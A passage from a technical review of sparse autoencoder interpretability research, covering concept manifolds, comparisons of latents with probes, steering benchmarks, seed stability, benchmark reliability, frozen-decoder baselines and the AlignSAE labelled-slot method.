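A dictionary of directions also fits poorly if a concept isn't a direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts with a continuous range of values in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. A manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or curved surface. The days of the week lie around a circle in the model's activations, while colours lie on a curved surface. When the researchers gradually moved the activations from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed smoothly, which is evidence that the shape affects the output.

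Sparsity tends to split such a shape into separate latents. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Four latents pointing along the positive and negative axes of the plane can reconstruct every day, but their activations add up to 1.27 on average. Seven latents, one per day, reconstruct each day with a single activation of 1. The L1 penalty therefore favours the seven latents, and the dictionary does not record that Wednesday lies between Tuesday and Thursday.

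Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole shape. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own region with almost no overlap. In *dilution*, many latents overlap and no small group spans the shape. They trained five types of autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. Even these mostly showed dilution, and rebuilding a shape took far more latents than the shape has dimensions. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

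The model represents the concept consistently as a curved shape, but the sparse autoencoder looks for straight lines and so splits the concept across several latents. Bhalla and colleagues partly undid the split by grouping latents according to which ones activate together or exclude one another. This recovered the shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They describe this as a workaround because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

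Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that curvature explains why changing one latent often steers a model badly. In the example, adding the latent for Thursday to the vector for Wednesday gives a vector of length 1.80 that points halfway between the two days. Reaching Thursday also requires lowering the Wednesday latent.

### Latents compared with probes

If latents matched the model's concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them should need less data than one that uses the raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained logistic regression on them. They compared this with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including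 logistic regression.

Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a practitioner's choice by picking the method that did best on validation data and measuring its AUC on test data, both with and without latent-based classifiers among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the latent-based classifiers had the best validation scores on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test AUC. Including them also gave no meaningful gain with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. When training data contained wrong labels, which make validation scores unreliable, the researchers compared the latent-based classifiers directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage.

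An earlier report from Anthropic found a slight advantage for latents. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that its baseline was too weak. When they took each latent's highest value over the whole text, as that report had done, latents won on 19.6% of tasks against classifiers that used only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% once the classifiers could also use the whole text.

Latents also did worse on average when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 after translation into French, and it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. It tracks the English phrase rather than the concept of a living room. This test doesn't show whether the model itself has a direction shared between the languages.

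Sometimes a latent closely matches a concept and only its label is wrong. One latent identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989 but was automatically described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Sparse autoencoders succeeded most clearly on sentences with wrong labels. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from about a quarter of the original labels. On those disputed examples, a single autoencoder latent matched the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. Across all the examples, the two methods were about equally accurate.

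Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might help a classifier only a little. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against the usefulness of current latents for classification than against the idea that latents correspond to concepts.

### Detection and steering

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared latents with other methods for detecting a concept and steering a model towards it. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models from the automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. The other methods learned from 144 short texts per concept, half of which expressed it.

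For steering, a language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero. The table shows averages over the four layers. LoRA fine-tunes a small set of added weights, and ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single vector for both tasks.

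| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent that best separates the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | |

The latents did worse at detecting concepts mostly because their descriptions were bad. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and picked the latent that best separated the training examples, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counts words did nearly as well, so the higher AUC doesn't show that the chosen latents represent more than typical vocabulary.

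Choosing a better detector didn't improve steering. The linear probe similarly had nearly the best detection score but one of the worst steering scores. As with concept activation vectors, the direction that detects a concept can differ from the direction that produces it. A latent has an encoder vector for detection and a decoder vector for steering, so selecting a latent by how well it detects a concept tests only the encoder vector.

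Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, reply that people should choose latents by their effect on the output. They give each latent an input score, which is high if the tokens that activate the latent overlap with the tokens its direction makes more likely. They also give it an output score, which measures how well it works as an output feature. One latent activates strongly on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Steering strongly with it makes the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing "primary school". In two Gemma models, latents with high output scores steered the text more coherently.

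Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, went further, using labelled data to select and name the latents. This brought sparse autoencoders close to LoRA on AxBench. Many of the directions needed for steering therefore seem to be in the dictionary, and Wu and colleagues' low score partly reflects which latents they used. But the improvement requires labels, which removes one of the main advantages of learning a dictionary without them. LoRA also scored well below prompting in the original comparison.

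Splitting may be another reason single latents steer poorly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents with the highest statistical scores aren't the best set for steering. Latents whose directions are similar to a probe's tend to steer about equally well, which suggests adding the related latents that a ranking leaves out.

### Training again from another random start

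Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that only about 30% of features recur when researchers retrain the same sparse autoencoder from a different random seed. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, cites this figure as a reason to doubt that the features are identifiable. The language model is the same in both runs, so the differences must come from training the autoencoder.

A latent that doesn't recur may still be correct. If a model has more features than the dictionary has latents, two runs can each find a different set of real features. Runs can also split a broad concept at different points. Bhalla and colleagues add that curved concepts allow many equally good dictionaries. For a circle of hues, a ring of latents works equally well after any rotation, so two runs could represent the same circle with different latents. Nobody has measured how much of the missing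 70% each explanation covers, and any one of those latents could be distorted, part of a split concept or noise.

If no latent from a single sparse autoencoder run matches a concept, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Another run may produce a matching latent, and a probe may detect the concept in the activations whether or not it does.

### Which benchmark scores track recovery

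Developers compare new types of sparse autoencoder with a suite of tests called SAEBench. Chanin checked whether autoencoders that score higher on these tests also recover the true directions better. He adapted three of the tests to SynthSAEBench's synthetic data, where the true directions are known. He trained 35 autoencoders of five types and ranked them by each test score and by MCC, which measures how well they recover those directions.

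- Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few latents, as Kantamneni and colleagues did.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents that matter most to a probe for one class and checks that the probes for related classes still work.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased probe, for example one trained on data where all doctors are men. It then deletes the latents for the unwanted property and measures how much of the bias disappears.

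The table shows the rank correlation between each score and MCC, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely. The probing row uses concepts that combine features the dictionary is expected to learn with rarer features.

| Test | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 and 16 latents) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP (10, 100 and 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
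| SCR (10, 100 and 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Of the three metrics, only sparse probing tracks recovery at every setting. TPP is unrelated to recovery at the usual setting of 10 latents. SCR looks acceptable at that setting, but a perfect dictionary, built from the true directions, scored lower on it than 11 of the 35 trained ones. On real language models, TPP and SCR scores with 500 latents also fell during training, as though training made the autoencoders worse. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

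Even in sparse probing, an autoencoder can get a near-perfect score while its directions are still far from the true ones. With 16 latents and simple concepts, nearly every autoencoder scored above 0.99, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Small improvements are also hard to tell from chance. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder that differed in one setting, each from three random starts. Only seven of 34 measures could reliably distinguish the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction, which can be good even when the directions are wrong. On several of the other measures, a different version scored best with each random start. The most reliable test of concepts was sparse probing on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets instead of the original five.

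## Sparse autoencoders with directions or labels fixed in advance

To check whether a benchmark score depends on learned directions, researchers can stop a sparse autoencoder from learning them and see whether the score falls. Korznikov and colleagues did this on the activations of two language models. Some scores hardly fell, so a high score isn't proof that a dictionary's directions are real. In a separate experiment, researchers reserved labelled slots in a dictionary for known relations, such as a person's birth city, but learned the directions through training.

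### Three partly frozen dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs alongside three restricted versions.

- The Frozen Decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value. The encoder still learns when to activate each latent.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each direction move, but only while its cosine with the random start stays at 0.8 or more.
- The Frozen Encoder keeps the encoder's weights random, so the starting values determine which inputs score highest on each latent. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

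They used two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, with 73,728 latents for Gemma's 2,304 dimensions and 131,072 latents for Llama. Besides explained variance, they compared three scores:

- For interpretability, a language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most. A second model then uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate the latent. Guessing gives 0.5.
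- Sparse probing, described earlier, uses the best one or five latents for each concept. Guessing again gives 0.5.
- Causal editing replaces some of the latent values for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", using a trained mask to choose which. The score averages how often the intended fact changes (Paris is now in Japan) and how often other facts stay the same (people in Paris still speak French).

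The table shows averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs on the earlier Gemma layer, with 160 active latents.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

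Interpretability averaged 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder (0.87 in the paper's abstract). Only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

In the abstract, Korznikov and colleagues write that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baseline scores for interpretability and causal editing come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and the probing score from the Frozen Decoder. No single baseline came close to the trained SAE on every measure. The Frozen Decoder's directions also contain some information about the model, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them to match the spread of its activations. When they drew the directions uniformly, explained variance was 0.430 and probing accuracy was 0.669.

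Across all the layers and both types of SAE tested this way, the trained version scored significantly higher on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing accuracy in 21 and on causal editing in 20. The Soft-Frozen Decoder came closest to matching it, with no significant difference in causal editing in any of its six comparisons. But with three runs per version, a real difference can easily go undetected. On the later Gemma layer, for example, probing accuracies of 0.806 and 0.758 did not differ significantly.

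Causal editing scores were informative only on the earlier Gemma layer. An edit that never changes anything scores 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for leaving the other facts unchanged, which averages 0.5. On the later Gemma layer and on Llama, every version, including the trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. One Frozen Decoder on Llama failed to train and explained none of the variance, yet it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

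### How a random direction can look meaningful

The interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder controls. A Frozen Decoder can therefore learn to detect a concept well while its decoder direction for that concept stays random. Similarly, a concept activation vector can detect stripes without pointing in the direction that stripes add.

The Frozen Encoder can't learn what to detect, but some of its latents still had clear topics, such as the names of sports teams. A language model gives similar words similar vectors, so the words that score highest on any direction tend to have something in common. Suppose team names have vectors near (3, 0), dates near (0, 3) and punctuation near (−2, −2). Their inner products with the arbitrary direction (0.6, 0.8) are 1.8, 2.4 and −2.8. A latent with this direction and a threshold of 2.1 responds only to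 dates, even though its direction is 37 degrees from theirs. Real thresholds are very selective. With 160 of 73,728 latents active at a time, the average latent responds to about one token in 460.

Sparse probing adds a second selection by picking the best of tens of thousands of latents for each concept. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that some latents in a dictionary this large will match a concept by chance. Such latents would tend to be active when the concept is present, but none of the random directions is likely to be close to the concept's own. In 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.09 with it.

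Causal editing can succeed even when no single latent has the concept's direction, because the mask swaps many latents at once. For example, if the concept's direction is (1, 0), neither (0.8, 0.6) nor (0.8, −0.6) matches it, but adding 0.625 times each gives (1, 0).

### How random the Soft-Frozen Decoder is

Korznikov and colleagues motivate the Soft-Frozen Decoder with results from an SAE trained the ordinary way. After 5% of the training steps, it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, even though most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. They suspect that SAEs get most of their performance from small adjustments to random directions. They also calculate that the chance that any Soft-Frozen latent can reach a given feature's exact direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵.

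But a latent can carry information about a feature's direction without matching it exactly. If *r* is the random start and *t* is a feature direction at right angles to it, the vector 0.8*r* + 0.6*t* has length 1 and satisfies the limit. Its cosine with *t* is 0.6, far above the 0.09 expected by chance. The Soft-Frozen Decoder can therefore learn a good deal about feature directions, and its vectors are only partly random.

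Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. The table adds the fully trained SAE, which is equivalent to having no limit, and the Frozen Decoder with uniformly drawn directions, which is equivalent to a limit of 1. The second column gives the highest cosine a latent can reach with a direction at right angles to its starting direction.

| Minimum cosine with random start | Room for a learned direction | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Causal editing |
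|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The 0.95 setting lets directions move by at most 18 degrees, yet this accounts for most of the gain in explained variance and causal editing over fully frozen directions. Learning therefore does affect causal editing. But the causal editing score is barely different when directions can move freely, which supports Korznikov and colleagues' main point about the benchmarks.

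### What follows from the baselines

Good scores for interpretability, probing or causal editing don't show that a dictionary has learned the model's directions, because dictionaries that couldn't have learned them get similar scores. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, SAEs also got similar interpretability and reconstruction scores on trained transformers and on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing.

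The baselines restrict the dictionary and leave the model unchanged, so their results don't show that language models lack real concept directions. They also don't show that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), a slower dictionary-learning algorithm began at an MCC of 0.87 when it started from a TopK SAE's dictionary. It began at 0.30 from a random dictionary and needed about 50 rounds to catch up.

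Korznikov and colleagues later narrowed their conclusion. In February 2026 they wrote that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In their abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, they conclude only that current evaluation metrics can't certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. They recommend that anyone presenting a new type of SAE also train the three baselines and compare the gaps on each metric.

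The closest to a published reply is *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the Frozen Decoder to embeddings of satellite images. On one set of embeddings, with 16 active latents, the trained SAE left 8.4% of the variance unexplained and the Frozen Decoder left 47%. On another set, the Frozen Decoder reconstructed the embeddings better than the 16 best fixed directions from principal component analysis (0.78 against 0.70), because it could choose a different 16 of its 1,024 random directions for each pixel. Both results concern reconstruction, and Korznikov and colleagues also found that trained SAEs reconstruct clearly better. But their synthetic tests showed that an SAE can reconstruct well with the wrong directions, so this advantage doesn't settle whether the trained directions are real.

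### Labelled slots in AlignSAE

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fixed labels instead of directions. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to memorise the birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city of 1,000 invented people. They then froze the model and trained an SAE on its activations at the last token of questions such as "Where did Thomas Heath Stafford go to college?" The SAE has 100,000 free latents and six slots, one for each of these attributes. As in Steerling-8B, training determines the direction that each slot writes.

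Training starts with reconstruction alone, then uses five loss terms together.

| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | average squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction | 1 |
| Sparsity | average size of the free latents' activations | 0.001 |
| Alignment | cross-entropy between the softmax of the six slots and the correct relation | 1 |
| Orthogonality | sum of the squared covariances between each slot and each free latent | 0.01 |
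| Value | cross-entropy when a small network predicts the answer's first token from the correct slot's activation | 0.5 |

The softmax turns the slots' activations into probabilities, so the alignment term rewards a higher activation in the correct slot than in the others. When Yang and colleagues skipped the initial stage of training on reconstruction alone, a measure of redundancy among the free latents rose from 4.76 to 157.80.

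In the second task, the model answers two-step questions such as "Who is the friend of the report of Avery?" It must name the person who reports to Avery and then that person's friend. Each of the 20 relations has its own slot. The "reports to" slot should have the highest value when the model names the first person, and the "friend of" slot when it names the second.

### Placement and reconstruction

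AlignSAE passes the placement test in the middle of the network. At layer 6 of 12, the correct slot had the highest activation for every training question and for 91.2% of questions with unfamiliar wording. At the first layer, these figures were 23% and 16.5%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Yang and colleagues attribute the low accuracy at the first layer to early layers representing mostly local information. In the two-step task, slot accuracy was also close to 100%.

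With 91 relations from Freebase, a public database of facts, slot accuracy was 98.7% on the training data and 75.7% on new data, compared with about 1% for guessing. The method can therefore handle many more than six slots, although the gap in accuracy between training and new data was wider than with six.

These figures compare the slots only with one another, so they don't show whether the slots stay inactive on text that involves none of the relations.

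The slot structure's effect on reconstruction is unclear. The mean squared error was 0.0742 at layer 6 and 0.0000653 at the first layer, about 1,100 times lower. Yang and colleagues attribute the higher error to the slot structure, but both SAEs were trained with the same loss terms, and activations at different layers can differ greatly in size. Measuring the effect would require an SAE without slots at the same layer. They trained such an SAE for other comparisons but did not report its reconstruction error.

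### Purity and containment

The value term works against purity because it trains each slot to carry more than its label. The small network has to predict the answer from a single number, the activation of the correct slot. A university slot could lower this loss by being 3.0 for people who attended one university and 3.1 for those who attended another. The slot would then leak the answer, as the "black wings" score leaked the species. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how much of the answer can be read from each slot.

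With six slots, the gap between the information that the best and second-best slots carry about a relation averaged 0.173, as a share of the total uncertainty about that relation. If each slot were active only for its own relation and all six relations were equally common, the gap would be about 0.93. The low figure suggests either that single slots are much less informative than the perfect accuracy implies, or that several slots carry similar information about the same relation.

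Containment depends on whether the free latents also encode the relations, and Yang and colleagues report no probe of those latents. Their closest measurement is the effective number of latents per relation, which was about one in most layers of AlignSAE and hundreds to thousands in the SAE without slots. The formula weights latents by their average activation, so a strongly active slot can outweigh many weak copies of the same information. It also counts latents that respond to every question, which inflates the figure for the SAE without slots.

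The orthogonality penalty discourages copies but doesn't rule them out. If the slots were exact yes-or-no labels and every covariance were zero, the average free-latent vector would be the same for every relation, and by the theorem in *LEACE*, no linear predictor could beat a constant guess. But the slots take a range of values, and the penalty has a low weight. Even if both conditions held, a nonlinear probe might succeed. The penalty also depends on the size of the activations, as Steerling-8B's independence loss does.

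### Swapping slots

To test whether the slots causally affect the model's answers, Yang and colleagues asked about one relation while activating the slot for another. In one example, they asked when Megan Kian Valencia was born and activated the work city slot. The model answered with her work city, "Framingham, MA". They describe the intervention both as replacing the slots' values before reconstruction and as adding a multiple of the new slot's direction to the activation.

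A swap counts as successful only if the model gives the correct answer for that person. At layer 6, the success rate was 54% at strength 1, 85% at strength 2 and 23% at strength 10. Elsewhere the paper reports 94.8% for the same task, but its analysis of failed swaps lists 154 failures and an error rate of 15%, which fits the 85% figure.

In about three quarters of those failures, the answer was still of the right kind, such as the wrong university when the university slot was active. Including these, answers were of the intended kind about 96% of the time. At strength 10, this fell only to about 87%, although most of the specific answers were wrong. A slot therefore controls the kind of fact the model gives more reliably than the specific fact. The intervention has the same strength for every person, so it doesn't indicate which city to name. The model must get that from elsewhere, such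 as the person's name earlier in the question.

In the two-step task, the slots identified the relations almost perfectly, but swaps succeeded only 7.86% of the time at the best strength, compared with at most 2.7% for the SAE without slots. Yang and colleagues explain that the intervention changes one position in one layer, while the model computes the final name by attending to all earlier tokens. Those tokens include the original question, so the model can still recover the relation that the swap was meant to replace.
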